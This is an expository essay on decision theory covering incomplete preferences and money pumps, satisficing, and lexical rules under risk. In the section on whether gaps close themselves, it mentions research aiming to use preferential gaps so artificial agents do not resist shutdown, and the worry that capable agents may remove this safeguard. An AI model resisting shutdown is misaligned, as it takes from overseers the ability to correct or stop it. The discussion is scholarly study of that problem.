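| She treats each offer as the only one and uses only the first part of the rule | She faces no uncertainty | Her preferences never force her into a sure loss |
| She picks the best-looking plan afresh at each point, using the full rule | She faces no uncertainty, or the chance of an event does not depend on what she plans to do after it | She never carries out a dominated plan |
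| She uses backward induction with the full rule | She may face uncertainty of either kind | She never carries out a dominated plan |
| She adopts an undominated plan and keeps to it | She may face uncertainty of either kind | She never carries out a dominated plan |

Backward induction normally can't proceed when a later choice could go either way. Petersen follows a procedure from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent solves a separate version of the problem for each way the later choice might go, then compares the solutions. An agent who reasons this way but follows only the first part of the rule can still end up with a dominated plan. Adding the rule's comparison with earlier plans prevents this.

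The results also assume that her preferences stay the same and that the series is finite. Her preferences may be intransitive, but they must not contain a cycle in which she likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Petersen works with exact probabilities, so the proofs do not cover the bettor with imprecise credences. They also do not refute Gustafsson, because an agent who follows the full rule violates Decision-Tree Separability. They show that an agent with gaps in her preferences can avoid dominated plans if her present choice is allowed to depend on past options.

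### Whether the gaps will close themselves

Petersen wrote in response to Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with incomplete preferences will make commitments that complete those preferences. The dispute began over artificial agents because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to keep them from resisting shutdown. Capable agents that get rid of their gaps may remove this safeguard.

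Wentworth and Lorell picture the agent as a committee. One member prefers skiing to the beach, another prefers the beach to skiing, and each can veto any swap it considers a loss. An invented example shows why the members might agree to give up their vetoes. A coin flip determines which voucher the agent receives. On heads, she gets skiing and may swap it for the beach. On tails, she gets the beach and may swap it for skiing plus a dollar.

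| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Skiing | Beach |
| Accept both swaps | Beach | Skiing + $1 |
| Accept only on tails | Skiing | Skiing + $1 |
| Accept only on heads | Beach | Beach |

With vetoes in place, the agent refuses to swap skiing for the beach, or the beach for skiing plus a dollar. If the members commit in advance to accepting both swaps, the chance of the beach stays at one half, and skiing becomes skiing plus a dollar. Each member gains half a dollar on average, whatever it thinks of the two holidays, so they all vote for the commitment. From then on, the agent acts as if the beach were worth more than skiing, but by less than a dollar.

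Choosing between refusing both swaps and accepting both is in effect the same as choosing between the two closed boxes. Under Hare's prospectism she must prefer accepting both, while Bales and colleagues would let her refuse both. So in this example, the argument for commitment works only if she must take the dollar when she can't see inside the boxes.

Thornley replies that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. An agent who follows his repair already gets the improvements that commitment is supposed to bring. If she foresees a route to A+, she will not settle for A. If she doesn't, she may miss A+, but she will not know that she has, so she has no reason to change. Thornley compares her to someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket, not knowing that it would have won.

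A designer with more foresight than the agent could still have a reason to fill the gaps in her preferences before she starts. Thornley answers that the designer would need to know which opportunities are more likely. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B without seeing what follows. In half the cases, choosing B would lead to A+, and in the other half, choosing A would lead to an improved version of B. If she picks A with probability p, the chance that she misses an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the first kind of case had a probability of 0.6, always choosing B would lower that chance to 0.4. But it would also change how often she ends up with each holiday, and she may not prefer the new mixture.

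Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered, so a rule that works on small, fully known series of trades may not help them. Thornley would have the agent assign probabilities to the offers. Suppose she thinks that if she swaps skiing for the beach, there is an even chance she can then swap the beach for skiing plus a dollar. If she plans to take that offer if it comes, the first swap gives her an even chance of the beach or skiing plus a dollar. The swap is better than keeping skiing if the offer comes, but if it doesn't, she has a gap between the beach and skiing. Thornley denies that she must prefer the swap. If she had to prefer any option that is better in some states and not comparable in the others, her preferences would be cyclic, as Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles showed.

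This answers the charge that she is choosing badly and removes one pressure to close the gaps in her preferences. But Wentworth also argues that the agent in Thornley's examples has no objection to closing them, and Thornley largely concedes this. An agent who prefers one option to another has a reason to resist losing that preference, because she would later make choices that she now regards as worse. An agent with a gap has no such reason to keep it, because however the gap closes, she will not choose anything she now regards as worse. Thornley calls this a serious limitation.

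### A maximiser in disguise

Thornley offers a pattern of trades to show that the repaired agent is not secretly maximising. The agent swaps skiing for the beach, swaps back, and then refuses to give up skiing for the beach plus a dollar. This seems to rule out a complete ranking, because an agent with one would not leave skiing for the beach unless the beach was at least as good. But a single series of trades is weak evidence either way. An agent who likes skiing best, and cares only about where she ends up, could make the first swap knowing that she could reverse it and end up skiing.

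A better test is to consider what the repaired agent would do in different situations. If her only options are skiing plus a dollar and the beach, she may take the beach. If her only options are the beach plus a dollar and skiing, she may take skiing. A maximiser could not be disposed to make both choices, because the beach would have to be worth more than skiing in the first situation and less in the second.

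She has less of this freedom when she plans for both situations at once. If a coin will decide which of the two offers she gets, those choices give her an even chance of the beach or skiing, while the opposite choices give her the same chances with a dollar added. Petersen represents the agent by a set of utility functions, and the opposite choices have a higher expected utility on every one of them, so she would have to avoid the original pair of choices. Similarly, she would have to avoid refusing both swaps in the table. Each of the three remaining policies is what some maximiser would do: one who likes skiing at least as much as the beach, one who likes the beach better by more than a dollar, or one who likes it better by less.

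Wentworth makes the same complaint about Petersen's rule. As he understands it, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if she had complete preferences that fit the plan, so she still completes her preferences, only all at once at the start. Petersen replies that the rule leaves several plans open, and that following one of them does not mean the others were worse. If a mule cannot compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but it could equally have set off towards the water.

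Petersen is right that the agent's preferences do not determine which ranking she will seem to have, but Wentworth is also right that once she has chosen a plan, her behaviour often fits a single ranking. It need not, because maximality can permit a plan that is not best on any one utility function, just as it permitted an option that was best on no probability function. An agent that fills every gap in its preferences by consulting one fixed ranking would obey Petersen's rule and be a maximiser for all practical purposes, whereas an agent that picks afresh in each new problem would not be a maximiser.

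Picking at random revives part of the argument for commitment. Suppose the agent in the table picks with equal probability between accepting only on tails and accepting only on heads. She then has a 1/2 chance of the beach, a 1/4 chance of skiing and a 1/4 chance of skiing plus a dollar. If she accepted both swaps, she would have the same chance of the beach and would always get the dollar if she skied. Each plan she might pick is undominated, but picking between them at random is worse than accepting both swaps. A defender of gaps can reply that she just picks a plan and does not evaluate the random procedure as a further option. That is harder to say of an artificial agent if its designer chose the procedure.

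### How far past options reach

An observer needs to know an agent's history as well as her preferences to predict what she will do. Suppose two people with the same preferences each hold a beach voucher and can swap it for a skiing voucher minus a dollar. The first started with the beach voucher and may accept, but the second gave up a skiing voucher to get hers and must refuse. Someone who watched only the second might conclude that she prefers the beach.

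With the full record, the agent becomes easier to predict over time, because each option she turns down can rule out a later one. Petersen calls this loss of freedom trammelling and asks whether it could eventually close all the gaps in her preferences. He argues that when she knows the whole series of choices in advance, there is no trammelling beyond what was already in her choice of plan. If she discovers unforeseen choices that lead only to outcomes she already knew she could reach, the rule leaves her as free as before to choose between those outcomes.

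Learning of new outcomes can restrict her choices. If she thought the choice was between skiing and the beach, took the beach, and only then learned that she could have skiing minus a dollar, the extended rule would require her to keep the beach. Petersen proves a limit on this effect. Suppose the outcomes fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. Then the rule always permits at least as many outcomes as there are classes, because she can never have turned down anything better than the best outcome in each class.

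The agent with the holiday vouchers does not meet that condition. She prefers skiing to skiing minus $10,000, and presumably prefers the beach to it as well. She can therefore compare each holiday with this third outcome but not with the other holiday, so the outcomes cannot be divided into separate classes. Petersen's limit suits gaps in preference that no amount of money could close. A designer might build such gaps into a machine, but people rarely have them between holidays. Under another of his results, she can still choose freely among outcomes she cannot compare, provided that her preferences are transitive, chance plays no part, and she prefers nothing else to any of those outcomes.

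The rule also requires the agent to remember past offers. Petersen treats later decisions as a continuation of the same series, so an offer she turned down ten years ago could decide what she does today. This is tolerable if her preferences have stayed the same, as his proofs assume. If they have changed, she may have no reason to follow the rule.

### Whether it is irrational to look back

Gustafsson objects that the lost option is a sunk cost. A theatre-goer who sits through a bad play because the ticket was expensive makes himself worse off for the sake of money he cannot recover. The agent holding the beach voucher does not make herself worse off in this way because, like Sally with her second bet, she gives up nothing that she wants more. If she may decide by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why she may not base the decision on her past instead.

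That makes looking back permissible, but the repair may need it to be required. Gustafsson can accept that the agent has this habit and still say that it would be rational for her to break it. In his four offers, the beach minus a dollar then remains a rational choice at the end, even though she will not make it, and precaution requires her to pay at the start to guard against it. She would be paying a dollar to prevent something she knows will not happen. If precaution has this consequence, that is a reason to doubt it, at least for agents who can reliably predict their own choices.

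However, she cannot keep all of Gustafsson's other premises. Suppose she is certain that she will keep the beach, makes the first swap, and then takes skiing minus a dollar after all. The first swap was reasonable given what she expected. If the second was reasonable too, she has knowingly paid a dollar for something she could have kept, without making any irrational choice. She must say either that the second swap was wrong because of what she had turned down, or that a series can be irrational even if no step in it is. The first answer fits the repair better, because it settles what she should do when the second offer comes. She must then hold that past options can settle a choice that her present preferences leave open. Elga's case of Sally was meant to make that claim look arbitrary, but here the agent can at least point to an identifiable loss that the second swap would complete.

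### Accepting the loss

One can also deny that the loss is irrational. A thesis at the Australian National University does so, denying that statewise dominance holds without exception and accepting some money pumps. On such a view, the agent who ends with skiing minus a dollar may have done nothing wrong. There is then no need to identify an irrational step, and she no longer needs to remember the options she has turned down.

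The result is easiest to accept when the series of trades happens once. The agent gave up skiing for something she did not regard as worse, then gave that up for something she did not regard as worse either, and the detour cost her a dollar. The result is much harder to accept when the trader comes back every day. The coin-tossing agent would lose about $91 in a year and still have only a voucher for one of the same two holidays, and she could have prevented this without once acting against a preference.

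Statewise dominance is what requires the agent to take the extra dollar in the game with one box, so anyone who allows exceptions to it must say where the exceptions stop. Someone who accepts money pumps could keep the requirement for single choices and drop it for series of choices. But the agent with the skiing voucher knew both offers from the start, and if the trader had asked her to choose between the three plans at once, she would have had to reject the one that cost a dollar.

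## Taking an offer that is good enough: satisficing

The agent with the two holiday vouchers could end up with less because she could not rank her options. A satisficer can rank her options but still takes one she knows is not the best, because it reaches a level she has set. The economist Herbert Simon named satisficing in the 1950s to describe people who stop searching once they find something adequate. Some philosophers later defended a more radical policy that lets an agent turn down a better option even when she has nothing left to search for.

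### When every offer has a price

Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time. Each offer costs her 2 to obtain and is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, regardless of the earlier offers. She knows all this, can wait as long as she likes, and cares only about how much money she ends up with.

If her best offer so far is r, the chance that the next one beats it is (100 − r)/100. An offer that does beat it is better by (100 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is therefore

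(100 − r)/100 × (100 − r)/2 = (100 − r)²/200.

She should keep waiting while this is more than 2 and stop when it is less. Setting (100 − r)²/200 = 2 gives (100 − r)² = 400, so r = 80. She does not need to look more than one offer ahead, because the gain from another offer shrinks as her best offer improves. Her best policy is to take the first offer of at least 80.

| Lowest offer she accepts | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average cost of offers | Average amount left |
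|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 6.7 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |

She is maximising when she accepts 81, though a neighbour might think she has settled for less than she could get. The next buyer might have offered 95, but he might also have offered 30, and no other policy leaves her with more on average.

A seller who had never done this calculation might also stop at 80 because it seemed enough. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes maximisers from satisficers by their reasons for stopping. The maximiser compares the cost of searching again with the chance of a better offer and the amount she would gain from it. At 80, the chance is 0.2 and the average gain from a better offer is 10, so another search is worth 2 on average, exactly what she would pay for it. The satisficer only needs to know what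 she wants, which is an advantage when she knows little about the market. Schmidtz notes that Simon also complained that maximising requires information people often lack.

That information may also cost more than it is worth. In the table, a seller who guesses 70 instead of 80 loses 1.7 on average, so she would be worse off if she spent 2 to find the exact level. Schmidtz similarly argues that looking for the best brand of toothpaste wastes time, and so does looking for the best moment to stop looking. He also mentions the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one that had 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, and he bought it.

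Schmidtz explains why such rules make sense by distinguishing one part of a person's life from the whole. Someone who insists on the best possible house may have little time left for her children or her work, so she may do better overall by accepting a good one. *Willpower Satisficing*, by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, likewise describes Simon's version as in effect a means to maximising expected value. Maximisers have no reason to object to this kind of satisficing.

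### When all the offers are on the table

Now suppose five buyers have made firm offers of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the seller can take any of them today at no cost. She still cares only about money. If she takes 80 because it is enough, she is satisficing in the radical sense. She also accepts a strictly dominated option, since 100 is better in every state.

Michael Slote defended choices of this kind in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). In one of his examples, a seller accepts a good offer at once, although he could wait a few days for a higher one without cost or risk. He accepts because his wants are modest, not because he fears the buyer will withdraw or dislikes haggling. In another, a woman hopes to be a really fine lawyer, like her mother, but has no wish to be the best lawyer she could be. She need not think that more ambition would damage the rest of her life. Slote believes that both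 people are reasonable by the standards of common sense, and that they should also count as reasonable under a theory of rationality.

He adds that people bent on getting the most out of every situation suffer anxieties that more casual people avoid. Schmidtz agrees, but takes this as a reason to satisfice in some parts of life so that the whole goes better. He also offers several explanations of the lawyer's modesty that a maximiser could accept. She may care about things other than success, find it easier to work towards a definite goal, or simply prefer moderation for its own sake, in which case a moderate career gives her something that a brilliant one would not.

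Schmidtz is more sceptical about the seller. He argues that people think it reasonable to accept a good offer because turning one down is risky in real housing markets. Slote therefore cannot stipulate that there is no risk and assume that the intuition would survive. To test it, Schmidtz imagines that offers of $200,000 and $210,000 arrive together and that the seller prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so she cannot justify choosing the smaller one on that ground, and whatever makes the larger offer better is a reason to take it.

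Slote denies that a satisficer needs a reason for her choice. A woman may grab a blouse without being able to say why she chose it over the others, and nobody would call her irrational. Schmidtz replies that choosing on impulse can be rational when she has a train to catch, but that this does not make it rational to choose a blouse she recognises as clearly worse.

The manuscript *We Are Optimizers* agrees with Schmidtz's conclusion but objects that his argument about the two offers assumes that a better price gives a better reason, which is what Slote disputes. It argues instead from the case of Moe, a seller who has five offers, each 20% higher than the last, and takes the fourth. If someone asks why he didn't take the third, he has to say that the fourth pays more. But the fifth pays more than the fourth, so the same answer counts against his choice. To defend it, Moe must explain why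 extra money matters up to a certain level and then stops mattering in the same way.

### Choosing less because it is enough

That kind of explanation must not appeal to some other benefit of taking less. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker describes two people who knowingly pass up the better option. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but takes less because of something else she cares about. She might take 80 from an old friend instead of 100 from a stranger, or refuse the higher offer because accepting it would break a promise. Suzy takes 80 because 80 gets her what she really wants. Tucker calls Mary a motivated submaximiser and only Suzy a satisficer.

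Tucker argues that almost everyone who has claimed to defend satisficing has really defended choices like Mary's. He includes Slote, whose moderate person always has a reason to choose what is best for her but may set it aside because she doesn't need more. Tucker counts this lack of need as a competing consideration. Mary's choice is also easier to reconcile with the ban on dominated options, because the stranger's 100 may not be better if the seller's utilities include the pleasure of helping her friend.

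Critics of Suzy usually argue in two steps. First, a better option always gives the agent some reason to choose it. Second, when she has such a reason, she may choose something else only if another consideration weighs against it. Suzy has no such consideration, so they conclude that her choice is wrong. Tucker accepts the first step but rejects the second, because he thinks a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. A reason that justifies a choice makes it acceptable unless something weighs against it, while a reason that requires a choice makes it wrong to choose otherwise unless something weighs against it. For example, the pain of an operation requires a patient to avoid it unless she has a good reason to go ahead, but the pleasure of a snack may justify eating it without making it wrong to go without.

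On the view Tucker sets out, an agent must choose the better of two options only if the other is not good enough. If the other is good enough, the improvement justifies choosing the better option but does not require it. Suppose someone can have a life containing 9,000,000 units of well-being or one containing 9,000,001. The extra unit is a reason to take the second life, but she does nothing wrong if she takes the first.

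The critics may say that she still has no reason to turn down the better life. Tucker answers that 9 million units of well-being are an excellent reason to choose the first life, and therefore to turn down the second. Those units would also justify choosing the second life, so they don't compete with the reason to take it, unlike Mary's friendship, which competes with her interest in the price. He also rejects the charge that satisficers defeat their own ends, because a person whose ultimate aim is to have at least 9 million units fully achieves it by choosing the first life.

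Tucker thinks there are as yet no good arguments that Suzy is right or that she is wrong. His distinction between justifying and requiring is coherent, and he is right that her critics mostly assume what they need to prove. But his account of what is good enough seems too permissive for the sale of a house. His working definition is that an option is good enough if the agent flourishes in it. A rich seller will flourish whatever she gets for the house, so under this definition she could accept 60 when she is offered 100. She could also give the house away to someone she has no wish to help, whereas Slote's seller at least wanted a good price.

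It is also unclear whether Suzy accepts an option that is, by her own standards, dominated. If she doesn't care how far above 80 the price is, then 80 and 100 have the same utility for her, and she is a maximiser whose utility stops rising at 80. When no offer is certain, she will do whatever gives her the highest chance of reaching 80. This complicates proposals to build artificial agents that satisfice. A satisficer departs from maximising only if she prefers 100 to 80, no other consideration offsets the difference, and she takes 80 anyway.

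Such a person can also trade downwards. Suppose she holds a firm offer of 100, and someone asks her to swap it for 90, then 90 for 80, then 80 for 70. If she judges each swap separately and counts anything from 80 up as good enough, her rule permits the first two swaps and forbids the third, so she can lose at most 20. But some satisficers set the level as a share of the best option available. If anything worth at least 90% of what she holds is good enough, ten permitted swaps could reduce 100 to about 35. She could avoid this by judging the whole series at once, since she would then have to finish with at least 90. Unlike her, the agent with a preferential gap never accepted anything she liked less than what she was holding, though she could lose a dollar every time she swapped her vouchers back and forth.

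### Satisficing in morality

Slote had proposed a moral version in 1984. Maximising consequentialism holds that an act is right only if no other available act would have better results. An evening at the cinema is then usually wrong, because the time and money could do more good elsewhere. Slote's satisficing consequentialism requires only that the results be good enough, which seems closer to what people ordinarily expect of each other.

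Satisficing consequentialism can permit an agent to intervene to make the outcome worse. Suppose that events will produce 100 units of good if she does nothing, and that 80 is good enough. The theory would permit her to step in and reduce the total to 80, even with no benefit to herself. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley examines several versions of the theory and argues that they all permit an agent to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

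Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* retells a case that the philosopher Tim Mulgan had described earlier. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. A bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a man called Bob, whose body will fall in front of it. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, so it achieves about 90% of the good that pushing the sandbag would. If 90% is good enough, satisficing permits her to shoot him.

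A maximiser might also have to approve of killing Bob if there were no other way to save the ten, but he could say that any alternative would have been worse, which the satisficer cannot say. The moral version is much harder to defend than Slote's original, because taking a low price for one's own house harms nobody else.

The obvious repair is to permit a worse outcome only when the better one would require some sacrifice from the agent. Bradley argues that attempts to do this fail. According to Slater, one attempt, inspired by the philosopher Garrett Cullity, does avoid permitting the pointless prevention of good, but Bradley rejects it because it permits self-interested acts that seem plainly wrong. Jason Rogers defended a more complicated version in 2010. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell summarises it as allowing an agent to choose a worse outcome only when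 the morally better alternatives are comparatively burdensome to her. She could not then reduce the total from 100 to 80 without sparing herself any burden, or shoot Bob if using the sandbag were just as easy. Chappell accepts the aim but thinks a simpler theory can achieve it.

### A ceiling on effort

Chappell measures the burden on the agent by how much willpower an act requires. He compares two cases in which a woman gives away a large part of her savings. In the first, she has never considered doing so before. In the second, she sets up the donation while sleepwalking and wakes from dreams that have got her used to the idea, so she only has to refrain from cancelling it. The money is the same in both cases, but Chappell thinks the moral demand on her is much greater in the first. He also points out that exercise can be hard for a lazy person even when it is good for him and he knows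 he will enjoy it.

His rule sets a limit, X, on the willpower that morality can demand. An act is permissible if and only if every alternative that would do more good takes more willpower than the act itself and more than X.

The second half of the rule applies to people who do more than they must. In Joe Horton's example, two children are trapped in a collapsing building. A passer-by can save one or both, but either way the building will crush her arms. Perhaps she may walk away, since the sacrifice is so great. But if she goes in, it seems wrong to save only one child when saving both would harm her no more. A ceiling alone would permit saving one, because that is better than saving neither, but the second half of Chappell's rule forbids it.

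The rule also covers the agent who reduces 100 to 80. If doing nothing is no harder for her than interfering, she must do nothing. If she is so malicious that holding back would be hard, Chappell raises her effort ceiling, X. He sets X at the amount of willpower a person must be ready to spend on the general good to count as having adequate moral concern, a standard he takes from a separate theory of when people deserve blame. A selfish man needs more effort than a kind one to meet that standard, so his ceiling is higher. If he becomes kinder and can meet it with a quarter of the effort, his ceiling falls by three quarters.

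This makes the moral agent more like Mary than Suzy in Tucker's distinction. She aims at the most good and may stop short only because going further would be too hard. Chappell calls his view constrained maximising. He also holds that she always has most reason to do the best act, and he uses the ceiling only to say when she deserves blame for doing less. So even if his repair works, it doesn't help the seller who takes 80.

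Chappell thinks the most serious objection concerns hobbies. Training for a marathon takes willpower that could nearly always do more good elsewhere, so his rule seems to forbid it. He replies that a lifelong policy of never spending effort on oneself would be far harder to keep than giving up any single run. He accepts that morality demands this policy of anyone who could keep it without strain. Slater had earlier raised a milder problem of the same sort. Suppose a man has no duty to take his mother out to dinner, but decides to. If she would enjoy her favourite restaurant slightly more than he would enjoy his, and both take the same effort, the rule forbids him to choose his own.

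### Slater's murder case

Slater's main objection uses a new version of the Bob case, in which pushing the sandbag is slightly harder than shooting Bob, counting both psychological difficulty and physical effort. Slater gives a general method for constructing such cases, with invented units of effort and good. The 6 in the table represents his "slightly more".

| Option | Effort | Good done |
|---|---|---|
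| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot Bob | 5 | 10 |
| Push the sandbag | 6 | 10,000 |

If the ceiling is 0, all three options are permissible, because each does as much good as anyone could do with the effort it takes. The rule therefore permits someone to commit murder when, with a little more effort, they could have done a thousand times as much good and killed nobody.

One reply is that pushing the sandbag is not too much to ask, since it takes so little effort, and so the ceiling must be at least 6. The bystander must then push the sandbag, and is forbidden to do nothing. A ceiling of 5 would still forbid her to do nothing, but would let her choose between pushing the sandbag and shooting Bob. No ceiling permits her to do nothing while forbidding her to shoot Bob, because the rule depends only on effort and results, and shooting Bob has better results than doing nothing.

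Chappell has a good answer to the case as it stands. Most people would find it much harder to kill a man than to push a sandbag. Someone who finds killing easier probably has too little concern for others. This callousness raises his ceiling, so he must push the sandbag and may not stand aside.

This answer is less convincing if the better option is hard for everyone. Suppose there is no sandbag, and the bystander's only way to stop the trolley without killing anyone is to let it crush her arms. A decent person might not be able to bring herself to do that, and few would blame her. Shooting Bob might also be very hard for her, but less hard than losing her arms. The rule then permits her to shoot him, and may even require it. Many people will think she may refuse to sacrifice her arms but may not kill Bob instead. To agree with them, Chappell would need a separate objection to killing, and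 he wants to explain morality without one. Slater considers two ways to amend such theories, and argues that each either leads to similar verdicts or makes morality too demanding again.

### Choices with no best option

In all these cases, some option is at least as good as every other, but John Pollock devised a case in which none is. As Schmidtz retells it, an immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves so quickly that however long he has waited, he would do better to wait one more day. Never drinking it is worst of all. Every option is therefore dominated, so a ban on dominated options forbids everything he could do, and so does maximality. Maximality also permitted none of the academic's three contracts, but that was because her preferences were circular, and the immortal's are fully ordered.

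Tucker describes a similar case, in which a genie offers someone any level of well-being she names. He reports that Roy Sorensen thinks she must choose irrationally, because she could always have named a higher level. Many other philosophers find it obvious that she may name some very high level and be content. If Sorensen is right, knowing that a choice is irrational doesn't help her choose, since that is equally true of choosing a wonderful life and choosing a miserable one.

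Schmidtz divides the immortal's problem into two choices. The immortal first chooses between settling on some day or other and leaving the bottle unopened for ever. Settling on a day is the better option, and nothing dominates it. He then has to pick the day, and may give himself an artificial limit, such as the end of the year, which makes New Year's Eve the natural choice. He cannot defend choosing New Year's Eve over New Year's Day, and can only say that he had to stop somewhere.

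If each day he instead compares only that day with the next, he will never taste the wine. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne examine this danger in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). In their best-known case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She may stay in the Garden of Eden if she takes a finite number, but must leave if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

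Satan advises her to consider the pieces one at a time. Whatever she does about the others, she is better off taking piece 1, because one extra piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every later piece. But if she follows this advice for all of them, she loses Eden. Taking every piece is therefore a dominated plan, since she would have been better off taking none.

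Eve has complete preferences, unlike the agent with the vouchers, and no doubts about the odds, unlike the bettor with imprecise credences. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that she needs the power to bind herself to a plan. If she has it, she should settle on some large finite number of pieces. If she doesn't, she may reason perfectly at every piece and still lose Eden, and they do not think her loss would show that she was irrational. On their view, a sure loss over an infinite series of choices therefore doesn't prove that the agent's beliefs or preferences are at fault.

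Setting a level that is good enough can help Eve a great deal. Suppose the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If she takes the first twenty pieces and stops, she leaves less than a millionth of the apple. The immortal may be unable to get so close to a best outcome, because if his wine improves without limit, then whatever day he picks, the wine would be twice as good on some later day.

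These cases show that a ban on dominated options needs exceptions. The natural amendment is to forbid them only when the agent has an undominated option. The immortal and Eve may then choose dominated options, but the seller with five offers still may not take 80, because the offer of 100 is undominated. Tucker reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Someone facing the genie may want as much well-being as she can get and stop at some amount only because there is no maximum. She therefore resembles Mary, and her case does not show that anyone may choose less simply because it is enough.

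A defender of Suzy could reply that whether the series ends shouldn't matter so much. Suppose the wine improves for a million days and then stops. The amended ban requires the immortal to wait for the millionth day, yet drinking the wine a day early seems no more foolish than it did when the wine improved for ever. This is a fair point about small differences, and a maximiser can agree that drinking a day early is a trivial mistake. But the seller who takes 80 is giving up a fifth of the price of her house.

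## Two skiers and a limit on risk: lexical rules and thresholds

The seller who takes 80 when she could have 100 gives up money for nothing. Someone who follows a lexical rule would give up any amount of money to avoid even the smallest loss in something she ranks above money. Dictionaries order words in the same way, with every word that begins with A before every word that begins with B, whatever the later letters.

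Moral philosophers have proposed many rules of this kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, mentions Kant, who held that one must keep a promise whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

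### A rule with two columns

Suppose a woman gives absolute priority to not killing anyone, and is deciding whether to drive a friend to the airport. Each outcome gets two numbers. The first is −1 if she kills someone and 0 otherwise, and the second covers everything else she cares about.

| Outcome | Killing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| She drives and all goes well | 0 | 10 |
| She stays at home | 0 | 0 |
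| She drives and kills a pedestrian | −1 | 0 |

To compare risky options, she averages each column separately. She chooses the option with the higher average in the first column and uses the second column only to break ties.

She will never choose a statewise dominated option, provided it does worse in at least one possible state. If one option does at least as well as another in every state, its number in the first column is never lower, so its average there cannot be lower either. If the two averages are equal, the options have the same first number in every possible state, so the better option has the higher average in the second column.

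The rule does break continuity, because no lottery between the best and worst outcomes in the table is exactly as good as the middle one. If a lottery has any chance p of killing a pedestrian, its average in the first column is −p, so staying at home is better. If p is zero, the lottery is a safe drive, which is better than staying at home.

She keeps the other three conditions behind expected utility, so she is not vulnerable to the money pumps that threaten agents with preferential gaps or cyclic preferences. Gustafsson believes he has compelling money-pump arguments for those three conditions, but for continuity he claims only "almost a money-pump argument". The more serious objection is that her rule requires very strange choices.

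### When any risk is too much

Suppose the drive has a one in a hundred million chance of killing someone. Its average in the first column is then −0.00000001, so she must stay at home even if the trip is worth ten billion in the second column.

Staying at home is not perfectly safe either, because she might leave a pan on the stove and burn down the building. So she must always look for the option with the lowest risk of killing anyone, and her other concerns matter only if two options carry exactly the same risk, which hardly ever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls the approach "implausibly fanatical" for this reason.

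Huemer raises the same problem for a lexical rule about goods. A donor can give to a charity that will greatly improve many poor people's lives, or to an art school that might discover the next great painter. If masterpieces have absolute priority, she must give to the school no matter how small the chance of a masterpiece. Almost anyone might produce one with enough training and money, so the search for masterpieces could take up every charitable donation in the world.

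A defender could say instead that the priority applies only when the agent is certain that the higher value is at stake. This avoids the absurd demands, but almost nothing is certain, so the priority would almost never apply. No donation is certain to produce a masterpiece, and no court can be certain that a defendant is innocent.

Some absolutists hope that agents can at least be certain of their own intentions. One version of the doctrine of double effect always forbids harming an innocent person intentionally, but sometimes permits causing such harm as a foreseen side effect. A pilot may not know whether his bombs will kill civilians, but perhaps he knows that he does not intend them to. Huemer replies that people might have intentions they are unaware of. More importantly, someone can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent, so absolutists still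 face the problem of risk, because they must specify how likely innocence has to be before the harm is forbidden.

A rule that forbids only harm the agent intends as harm to the innocent might not cover a pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government into surrendering. He could say that he meant to kill the inhabitants but did not care whether they were innocent. Defenders of the doctrine use this case as a standard example of what it forbids.

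### The two skiers

The usual repair is to add a threshold. If the chance of violating the higher value is below the threshold, the agent may weigh that chance against other things. If the chance is above it, the act is forbidden whatever good it would do. Critics ask why the limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2%. A defender can answer that many reasonable limits, such as speed limits, are somewhat arbitrary. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) describes a problem that arises wherever the limit is set.

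Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Her moral theory requires her to kill people who are deliberately attacking others, but absolutely forbids her to kill anyone who is a threat by accident. She does not know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

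Suppose the threshold is 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The theory permits each shot considered on its own, because 4% is below the threshold. But it forbids her to shoot both skiers, because the chance that both are guilty is only 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, which leaves a 7.84% chance that she kills at least one innocent person.

Sometimes it isn't odd that two acts are each right but doing both is wrong. In one of Huemer's examples, a bomb-disposal officer can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. The effect of each cut depends on whether she makes the other. In the skiers case, each shot saves ten people and carries the same 4% risk regardless of the other shot. Huemer thinks that if two acts are each right whether or not the agent does the other, then doing both must be right.

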